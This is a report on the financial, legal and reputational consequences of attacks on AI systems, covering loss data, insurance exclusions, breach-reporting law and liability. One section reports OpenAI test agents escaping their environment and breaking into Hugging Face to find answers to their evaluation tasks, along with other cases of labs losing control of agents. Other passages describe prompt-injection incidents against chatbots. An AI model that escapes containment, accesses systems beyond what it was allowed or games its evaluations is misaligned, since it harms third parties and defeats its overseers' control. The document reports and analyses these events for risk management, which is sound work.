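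The figures are still some evidence that attacks on AI can be as expensive as other serious breaches, but they don't justify adding $1 million to a cost estimate just because the target is a model.

### How widely losses vary

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) is a useful check on IBM's averages because it uses public records instead of interviews. Its main source is a database of more than 150,000 security incidents compiled from company filings, court cases, breach notices and similar documents. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsored the study.

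For incidents from 2015 to 2024 with a known loss, the median was $603,000, so half cost less than that. The mean was $14 million, 23 times as much, because a few enormous losses pulled it up. One incident in twenty cost more than $32 million. Losses also depended heavily on the victim's size:

| Victim's annual revenue | Median loss | Exceeded by one loss in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
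| $100 million to $1 billion | $466,700 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

If the hypothetical retailer has revenue of less than $100 million, IBM's average of $4.99 million is about 14 times the median loss for companies of its size, but only a little more than half the loss in the worst one in twenty cases. A company that planned around the average would therefore overestimate the loss from an ordinary incident and underestimate the severe loss it might have to survive. Cyentia found that the largest 5% of losses exceeded the victim's annual revenue.

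Insurance claims have a similar spread. In the NetDiligence study, 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. According to Carrier Management (2025), claims ranged from under $1,000 to over $500 million, and eight exceeded $100 million. Those eight made up less than 0.1% of the 9,171 claims whose costs were analysed, but they add at least $87,000 to the average claim.

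IBM's method excludes very small and very large breaches, and the largest in the 2025 edition involved 113,620 records. This makes its average more stable from year to year, but an organisation can't use the study to estimate how bad the worst case could be.

Cyentia's figures mostly cover direct costs that appear in public records, so they probably understate each loss. They may also overrepresent expensive incidents, since one that leads to a lawsuit is more likely to leave a public record than a cheap one that a company handles quietly. The decade's median may be too low for today, since Cyentia's separate trend analysis puts the median for 2024 at $2.9 million. The study has no category for attacks on AI systems, but it finds that losses vary widely by type of incident, with a recent median of $3.2 million for ransomware and $6,900 for accidental disclosure and insider misuse. Losses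 from attacks on AI systems could easily vary as much, for example between an attack that makes a chatbot swear and one that empties its document store.

### Who finally pays

The customer or the supplier may bear the cost of this type of theft, or they may share it, depending on the contract and on how willing the supplier is to help. In the Mexican case, Maruccia reports, a Google representative said that customers are responsible for securing their own keys under the company's "Shared Responsibility Model", and the developers said Google had offered no reduction. In METR's case, the developer that had given away the credits was not paid for the computing power.

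Consumers may bear the loss when an AI agent misspends their money. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an agent to a person who has borrowed a credit card. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the bank is likely to treat the purchase as authorised. American Express was the only card provider Kiplinger knew of that offered protection against an agent's incorrect purchases. The article relies on the head of a company that sells identity checks, and it mainly discusses mistakes rather than attacks. A customer whose agent obeyed an attacker's hidden text may have a better argument for a refund, but may still not get one.

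Insurance spreads the cost further, but only within the policy's terms, and the policy may not cover the loss at all. If a small company has cover of up to $5 million and loses $9.1 million, it must pay the remaining $4.1 million itself, plus the deductible (the first part of any loss, which the policyholder agrees to pay).

### How insurance divides the losses

Insurers separate a policyholder's own losses (first-party) from claims that others make against it (third-party). If an AI supplier's service goes down for a day, the supplier can face both, because it loses fees and a customer can demand compensation. The four classes of consequence don't make this distinction, so an organisation has to go through its list a second time and compare it with its insurance policies.

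The law firms Jones Day (2026) and Fenwick describe which traditional policies may respond to losses involving AI. For the invented retailer and its supplier, the main possibilities are these:

| Loss | Whose loss | Policy that may pay |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer loses sales while its agent is off | Its own | Cyber or property insurance |
| The retailer investigates the leak and warns customers | Its own | Cyber insurance |
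| The attacker keeps money the agent refunded | Its own | Crime or cyber insurance, depending on how the policy defines theft |
| Customers claim compensation for leaked addresses | A claim by others | Cyber, technology errors-and-omissions or general liability insurance |
| The retailer blames its supplier's faulty software | A claim by others, against the supplier | Technology errors-and-omissions insurance |
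| Shareholders sue the retailer's directors | A claim by others | Directors-and-officers insurance |

Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, so they might cover an AI loss only because nothing excludes it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. They are now trying to remove the uncertainty, and Fenwick finds that they more often do so by excluding AI than by expressly covering it.

In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35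 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and finished work.

These exclusions affect only claims that others make against the retailer, since general liability insurance never covered the retailer's own lost sales. Suppose an attacker gets the retailer's agent to tell customers that a faulty heater is safe, and the heater burns down someone's house. If the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse the claim because the damage arose from generative AI, even though an attacker caused the bad advice.

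The definition of generative AI can be interpreted in different ways. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a US association of insurance agents, gives the definition as a model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A customer-service chatbot clearly fits. A model that only scores payments for fraud doesn't create content in the usual sense, but an insurer might call its score a response.

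In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a much wider exclusion for directors-and-officers, errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies. It applies to any use or development of AI, the policyholder's AI procedures, and any breach of a legal duty concerning AI. An AI supplier could then have little reason to buy errors-and-omissions insurance, since nearly everything it sells uses AI.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" them. But in July 2026, Verisk's Joe Lam told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting his company's wording. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use it. She expected some form of AI exclusion to spread quickly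 to most types of insurance, although some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead. No leading court case had settled how to interpret the exclusions.

A manager can learn more from the organisation's own insurance policies than from predictions about the insurance market. It helps to ask the insurer about specific events, in writing and before renewal. For example, a manager could ask, "If hidden text in a customer's message makes our agent issue €20,000 in refunds, which policy pays?" A vague question such as "Are we covered for AI?" is much easier to evade.

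## Legal consequences

Few laws mention prompt injection or model extraction. An attack on an AI system usually becomes a legal matter because of what it does to someone's data, safety or money. A lawyer will therefore first ask whose records the attacker read, where those people live, and when the organisation found out.

The legal process usually starts with an event that a law treats as serious enough to report, such as a leak of personal data, an injury or a loss that matters to investors. The organisation then has a deadline for telling a regulator, and sometimes the people affected. The regulator may investigate, and may then close the case, order changes or impose a penalty. It can also investigate without a report, for instance after reading about the attack in a newspaper. People who suffered harm can bring their own claims without waiting for the regulator.

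### Why a small attack can set off a large duty

An attack's technical severity does not determine whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to report it. If a hidden instruction makes a retailer's AI agent reveal a single address, that of a customer who moved to escape a violent partner, the retailer must notify the data protection authority and warn the customer. The theft of the retailer's entire demand-forecasting model would get a much higher technical score, but the GDPR would not require the retailer to tell anyone if the model contained no personal data.

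California's SB 53 regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. Under its provision on theft, stealing a model's parameters counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Without such harm, the developer might not have to report the theft to the state, even if the model cost a billion dollars to train.

Whether an attack must be reported can depend on the kind of data exposed as well as the amount. The GDPR gives health data special protection. If a hospital model was trained only on people with HIV, an attacker who learns that one patient's record was in the training data also learns that patient's diagnosis, which could be enough to trigger a duty to report.

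### The main duties to report

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, where feasible | The data protection authority | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A personal data breach that is likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected | The same |
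| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
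| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A flaw that attackers are exploiting in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a final report later | The national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| US SEC rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public, through a filing | No single cap |
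| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation |

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes the unlawful alteration or loss of data as well as its disclosure, so an attacker who poisons a customer database can trigger the duty to report under Article 33 without reading any records. Article 83 also sets a higher maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of turnover for violating the regulation's basic principles, which include keeping personal data secure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk is high. The 72-hour deadline applies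 until the proposal becomes law.

The AI Act is unusual in naming attacks on AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to resist data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Violations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses like these two, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73's reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it probably won't apply until the same dates.

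Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The law does not set a reporting deadline in days, but under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, developers who signed the safety chapter should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters, within five days.

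The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, but its provisions on fines take effect only on 11 December 2027. The Act covers devices and software that companies sell, along with the online services those products need to work. It would cover a robot vacuum cleaner with a language model in it, but usually not a chatbot that people use only on a shop's website.

Unlike the other deadlines, the SEC's starts when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but it has some time to investigate first. A leak of 400 addresses might not matter to investors in a large listed company, but the company would still have to report it under the GDPR. The theft of a valuable model that contains no personal data could require a report to the SEC but not under the GDPR. Unisys, an IT company, agreed in 2024 to pay $4 million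 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about a hack.

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies only to the few developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

Most of these deadlines start when an organisation learns of the incident, so one that monitors poorly can report later without missing them. Meta took 44 days to discover the misuse of its account recovery tool, and a 72-hour deadline would have started only then. However, a regulator can treat poor monitoring as a security failure in its own right, which reduces the advantage of detecting incidents late.

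### A leak of customer data, hour by hour

The weekend attack on the retailer shows how the GDPR's deadlines work. Suppose the retailer is based in the EU, has an annual turnover of €80 million, and bought its agent from a supplier.

| Time | What happens | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | An employee notices strange refunds. The retailer switches the agent off and saves its logs | Nothing yet, because this looks like theft without a leak |
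| Monday, 14:00 | The logs show that the agent gave the attacker the names, addresses and purchases of 400 customers | The 72 hours begin |
| Tuesday | A lawyer and the head of customer service consider what a stranger could do with the data | The retailer must judge whether the risk to customers is high |
| Wednesday | The retailer writes to all 400 customers | Article 34 requires a plain description of the leak, its likely consequences, the remedy and a contact |
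| Thursday, 14:00 | The retailer has sent the authority what it knows so far | The Article 33 deadline expires, but the retailer can add details later |
| The following weeks | The authority asks for the supplier's contract, the agent's permissions and any security tests | The retailer must cooperate |
| Months later | The authority closes the case, issues a reprimand or order, or imposes a fine | The retailer can appeal, and customers can claim compensation |

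The 72 hours start at 14:00 because European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A brief investigation beforehand is acceptable, but waiting until Friday to open the logs would not be. The 72 hours include nights and weekends.

If the supplier had noticed the leak first, it would have had to tell the retailer without undue delay, and the retailer would still have had to tell the authority. The two companies may disagree about what counts as "undue delay", so a contract that gives the supplier 24 hours is worth having.

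The maximum fine is a poor estimate of the actual one. The maximum for the retailer is €10 million, an eighth of its annual turnover, because that is higher than two per cent of turnover (€1.6 million). But a fine must be proportionate, and Article 83 requires authorities to consider how many people were affected, how careless the organisation was and what it did to limit the damage. Letting the agent read all customers' orders, when it needed only those of the customer it was talking to, would count against the retailer. Warning people within two days would help its case.

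None of the other duties in the first table applies, because a customer-service agent of this kind isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the retailer neither develops general-purpose models nor sells shares in the United States. A lawyer could work this out for each AI system in an afternoon, before any attack, which would leave more of the 72 hours for finding out what leaked.

### Claims by people who suffered harm

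An organisation that reports an attack on time can still be sued. In a negligence claim, the person suing generally has to show that the organisation owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. A successful attack doesn't prove carelessness, since careful organisations can suffer one too. No complete defence against prompt injection exists, so the argument in such cases is likely to be about what the organisation allowed its agent to do. For example, if a chatbot obeys a clever prompt and reveals people's addresses, the organisation will find it harder to defend its decision to give the chatbot access to all of them than the chatbot's failure to resist the prompt.

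A contract claim depends on what the parties promised each other. Suppose a retailer loses €150,000 in an attack on its AI system and blames the supplier, but their contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of €30,000. Even if the retailer wins, it bears the other €120,000. The retailer's customers never signed that contract, so the limit doesn't normally affect their claims.

Consumer law prohibits misleading statements and unfair business practices. If the retailer's website promised that "our assistant can only see your own orders", the leak would show that the promise was false. A regulator can often act on a false promise without proving that any customer lost money.

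One lawsuit can combine several of these grounds. In December 2025, Jon Woodard, a Californian, sued OpenAI and Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use websites, after hackers obtained data about OpenAI's users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that the data included names, email addresses, locations and browsers. Woodard alleges that both companies violated common-law duties, California law and an implied contract to protect the data. He filed a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, as did people who sued the AI training-data company Mercor after a breach in 2026. Woodard's case shows that a leak at a supplier can lead to a lawsuit against the customer-facing company too.

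In Europe, people can also claim compensation under the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case that followed the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, which exposed the data of millions of people. The court held that the hack alone didn't prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove it was adequate. It also held that a person's fear that someone will misuse their data can count as damage. The retailer therefore can't defeat a claim merely by showing that an attacker caused the leak, and a customer whose address leaked may have a claim even if no one ever misuses it.

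### The EU's new rules on defective products

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

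Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in an AI-controlled heating system and makes it overheat, starting a fire that destroys the owner's house. The owner can claim against the manufacturer if the flaw made the product less safe than people are entitled to expect. The attacker's part in the fire doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the owner. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the flaw appeared after the sale if it could have fixed the flaw with a security update. If the defect was in a model that another company supplied as a component, that company may be liable too.

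These cases can be hard to prove, because the evidence is in the manufacturer's logs. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, can presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

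The new directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover a company's lost income or a leaked address on its own. It therefore matters much more to makers of AI-controlled cars and household devices than to the retailer. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for careless use of AI in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

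### Orders to delete a model or its data

A regulator can also order a company to delete data, or a model trained on it. For a company that depends on the model, this can be worse than a fine, because the company can't restore the model from a backup.

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement with Ring, Amazon's home camera company. The FTC had accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, using videos to train algorithms without consent, and doing too little to stop hackers from taking over customers' accounts. Under the settlement, Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete the data, models and algorithms it had derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully.

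Ring had to delete models because of its own use of the videos. A break-in doesn't make an organisation's training data unlawful, so an attack alone seems unlikely to lead to such an order. But investigators who arrive because of an attack may ask where the training data came from. If the retailer had trained its agent on customers' private messages without a legal basis, the authority examining the weekend's leak could discover that too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took the view in 2024 that authorities may order the deletion of unlawfully used data and, where that isn't enough, of the model itself.

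A company that keeps records of which data went into each version of a model may have to delete only the affected versions instead of all of them. Offering to make the model "unlearn" the data rather than deleting it would be risky, because unlearning worked poorly in the experiments on backdoors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important cases so far over damage by AI agents concern OpenAI. In July 2026, agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports California's figure of about 700 agents and Hugging Face's estimate that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks.

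The incident was a break-in for Hugging Face but a loss of control for OpenAI, since no outsider had hijacked the agents and OpenAI says that nobody told them to break in. It therefore falls outside this report's definition of an attack. The lawsuits are still relevant to attacks because they concern who is legally responsible when an agent does something its owner didn't intend.

Hugging Face hasn't sued OpenAI and has indicated that it won't take legal action, according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), which also reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed a complaint in San Francisco on 29 September, alleging that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law. LASST wants a court order that would stop OpenAI's agents from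 entering other people's systems without permission and make the company change its development practices.

LASST has to show that it has standing to sue, since as far as it knows, it wasn't hacked itself. A private party suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST claims that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. This argument could succeed, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation could sue after spending staff time on countering an allegedly unlawful practice, as long as the work wasn't just preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

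On 1 June 2026, before the break-in, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to its users. PPC Land (2026) lists claims under consumer law and for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. The state later cited the break-in, which happened at a company in another state, when it asked for a temporary injunction. National Law Review reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

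Other states investigated the incident. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states that demanded information about it. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. Bonta served the subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

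The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the company's handling of the investigation worsened its legal position.

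California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly. Bonta has cited "80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI reported to the state, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

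California relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. It argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it threatens everyone with a computer on the internet. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged misconduct, give up any profits from it, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

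The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face found in its logs, the penalty would be $88 million. Counting every Californian who saw a misleading safety statement could make the penalty far larger. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could easily cost more than $88 million.

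OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the agents' behaviour and promised to keep working with the state. No court has decided whether California's allegations are true.

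In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. Such an investigation can be expensive even if it ends without a penalty, because the company has to find and review documents and make its executives available.

### Who answers for an agent's acts?

A California law in force since 1 January 2026 limits OpenAI's ability to argue that its agents acted on their own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without such a law when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible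 for its own wrong advice about refunds. However, nobody had attacked that chatbot, and a small-claims decision from British Columbia doesn't bind other courts.

Even with one defence removed, LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, because California's computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission or causes someone else to. In his complaint, Bonta stresses OpenAI's statement that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. That helps the state argue that the company's monitoring was poor, but it may make it harder for LASST to prove knowledge. LASST could answer that OpenAI knew enough about its models' behaviour beforehand, but a court may require more than knowledge of a risk.

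The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, generally requires intentional access, which makes it difficult to apply when the intruder is an autonomous agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the Act in such a case. It also raises the question about Anthropic, because the company's models got into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

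The dispute in California will probably depend on what OpenAI should have foreseen. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Bonta calls the incident entirely foreseeable. His complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company understood the danger.

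Anthropic may face the same problem over its statements to investors. In October 2026 it published the registration document for its planned stock market listing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledges that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, and that a model could act against its user's intentions, for example by gaining access to other organisations' systems. Such warnings help protect a company from investors who later say it hid the risk, but not from the owner of a system that its model damages. That owner's lawyer could quote the warnings to show that Anthropic foresaw the harm.

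Suppose an attacker hijacks the retailer's agent with hidden text in an email, making it log in to a wholesaler's ordering system and delete the wholesaler's records. The attacker is clearly liable but may be impossible to find, so the wholesaler will seek compensation from the retailer, which gave the agent access, and from the developer whose model followed the email's instructions. Section 1714.46 wouldn't allow either of them to blame the agent's autonomy, but they could still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and argue that someone else was at fault.

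Blaming the attacker may not protect the retailer or the developer from liability. In negligence law, a stranger's crime doesn't usually excuse someone who had a duty to guard against that kind of crime, and security specialists have warned about prompt injection for years. The retailer would be in a better position if the agent had needed a person's approval to delete anything, as would the developer if it had told customers plainly that its model could follow hidden instructions.

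The cases against OpenAI could establish whether a developer is responsible for what its agents do without instructions, and how much testing and monitoring a court expects. They can't directly establish how a developer, a deployer and an attacker should share liability, because nobody hijacked OpenAI's agents. They may also end in settlements, with no ruling on the law. For now, the retailer and its supplier can agree in their contract which of them pays if someone hijacks the agent, but the wholesaler isn't bound by that agreement and can still sue both.

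## Reputational consequences

Reputational damage depends on who hears about an attack, what they conclude, and whether they change their behavior. If a customer thinks less of the invented retailer after its warning letter but keeps buying from it, the retailer loses very little.

### Who loses trust, and what they do next

The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* describes research in which frightened customers tended to stop using a breached retailer's website, while angry ones complained. Others kept using the site but removed their card details or gave false personal information. The retailer would still count them as loyal customers, but its records about them would be less useful.

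Business partners can act faster because their own data and systems may be at risk. They can ask for a security audit, disconnect a product (as Salesforce did with Salesloft's), or suspend a contract (as Meta did with the training-data company Mercor).

After an attack, staff may leave, or they may stay but stop trusting the tool. If claims handlers at the insurer with the poisoned model recheck every result from then on, the insurer loses the time the model was supposed to save. There is little research on this.

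After an attack, investors can sell their shares in the company, and lenders can charge it higher interest. Regulators can inspect it more often and accept fewer of its assurances. The company's response to the attack can also reduce regulators' trust, so California's allegation that OpenAI gave thin answers to the state's subpoenas could matter beyond the lawsuit.

### Distrust of the system, its owner or AI in general

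If an attack on a retailer's AI agent makes customers lose trust only in the agent, they may keep shopping but insist on talking to a person, so the retailer needs more staff. If they lose trust in the retailer, they shop elsewhere. If they lose trust in AI systems generally, a competitor's chatbot also loses users, although nobody attacked it.

People can easily misjudge what an AI system can do after seeing it fail. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the summary of experiments in which people assumed that AI finds the same tasks difficult as humans do, and so read too much into its failures at tasks humans find easy. A customer who sees a chatbot obey a silly instruction would be right not to let it handle refunds, but may also decide that it can't look up an order, when it might do that well.

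People seem to blame a company less for an algorithm's error than for an employee's. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on this. In one, 157 American adults read that an electronics retailer had advertised a Covid-19 charity campaign with a slogan about "the Chinese virus". Half the versions of the story attributed the advertisement to an algorithm, and half to managers. Participants could then donate part of their $1.50 fee through the company. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm was at fault and 8 cents if managers were.

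The forgiveness was only partial. In a related study, participants rated an investment company whose error had lost its customers money. The average rating was 4.55 when an algorithm had made the error, compared with 5.55 when an algorithm was used without error. For human financial managers, the ratings were 3.63 with the error and 5.31 without it, a larger drop.

Srinivasan and Abi attribute the difference to how much of a mind people see in whatever made the error. People think an algorithm is less able to intend and plan, so they hold it less responsible, and the company benefits. The benefit shrinks if the algorithm has human features, learns from data, does a subjective task or interacts with customers. A customer-service chatbot with a friendly name has at least three of these characteristics, so its owner can't count on much benefit. None of the experiments described here involved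 an attacker, who would give people someone else to blame but might also make the company look careless.

After an algorithm makes a mistake, people are more likely to expect similar mistakes from other algorithms than they are to expect them from other people after a person makes the same mistake. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make similar mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Others read that a person had made it, and rated a person in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In the other studies with this comparison, the gap ranged from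 roughly half a point to one point, and people who worked in technology showed it too.

The reason appears to be that people think algorithms are much alike. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the gap nearly disappeared. It also disappeared when a person supervised the second algorithm. This suggests that the retailer could reassure customers by having staff approve refunds when it relaunches its agent. However, the experiment was about government benefits and measured opinions, not purchases.

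In another of these studies, participants considered a mistake by one algorithm, person or brand and rated how likely another of the same kind was to make it. They gave 5.14 for another algorithm and 4.21 for another brand. An attack on the retailer's agent may therefore do more harm to other companies' agents than to other retailers.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested reactions to a scenario in which an office assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for missing a deadline. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was a named AI, but they didn't think worse of humans in general when it was a named human.

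That contrast is less surprising given that everyone already knows many decent humans. Manoli and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between chatbot assistants and human personal assistants as groups, and found no significant difference in how far the blame spread. The evidence that one AI failure damages trust in other AI systems is fairly good, but whether people seem to treat AI more harshly than humans depends on which groups are compared.

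### How often is the main damage reputational?

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and other sources. It kept 68 in which a text chatbot had misbehaved in a way that could harm the organisation using it, and in which much of the conversation was public.

Each incident was assigned to one class of harm, based on its most serious consequence for the business. Reputational damage accounted for 87%, legal liability for just over 10%, and financial loss for two cases. About a fifth of the reputational cases were severe, and the owner often took the chatbot offline. If these percentages refer to the 68 incidents, about 59 were reputational, and about 12 of those were severe.

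Le Jeune and colleagues name six of the severe cases, but not all of them were attacks:

| Chatbot | What it did | Did users provoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, by Microsoft | Posted racist messages | Yes |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealer | Agreed to sell a new car for $1 | Yes, a user told it to agree with everything customers said |
| DPD, a parcel company | Swore and wrote a poem criticising DPD | Partly. A customer asked it to, but DPD blamed a faulty update |
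| Luda, a South Korean companion chatbot | Made hateful remarks about minorities | Partly. Some users goaded it, but it had learned from real people's messages |
| Tessa, run by a US eating-disorder charity | Gave dieting advice | No |
| Google's AI Overviews | Suggested putting glue on pizza | No |

The car dealer's case is the clearest example of direct prompt injection, even though it was a prank and the dealer didn't hand over the car. DPD's case is borderline. The customer was annoyed that the chatbot couldn't find his parcel and set out to see what else it would do. DPD switched off the AI part of its chat service.

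Deliberate abuse by users caused only 15% of the incidents in the whole collection, or about ten. Flaws in the model caused 76%, and other technical faults caused the rest. The 87% figure therefore mainly reflects chatbots that embarrassed their owners without an attacker's help. Incidents in which users disrupted the chatbot, for example through prompt injection, more often had a medium or high impact, but there were only about seven.

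### Why the 87% is probably too high

Incidents enter these collections because somebody publicised them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and a similar database, AIAAIC, rely mainly on news and trade media. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Victims have little reason to publicise an attack that quietly runs up their computing bill.

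Collections of attacks drawn from news reports can greatly overstate the share that mainly harm reputation. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks, 100 mainly damage the victim's reputation and 900 mainly cost it money or take up staff time. If 60% of the first group reach the news but only 1% of the second do, a researcher who relies on news reports will find 60 attacks from the first group and 9 from the second. Attacks that mainly damage reputation will then make up 87% of the collection, although their true share is 10%.

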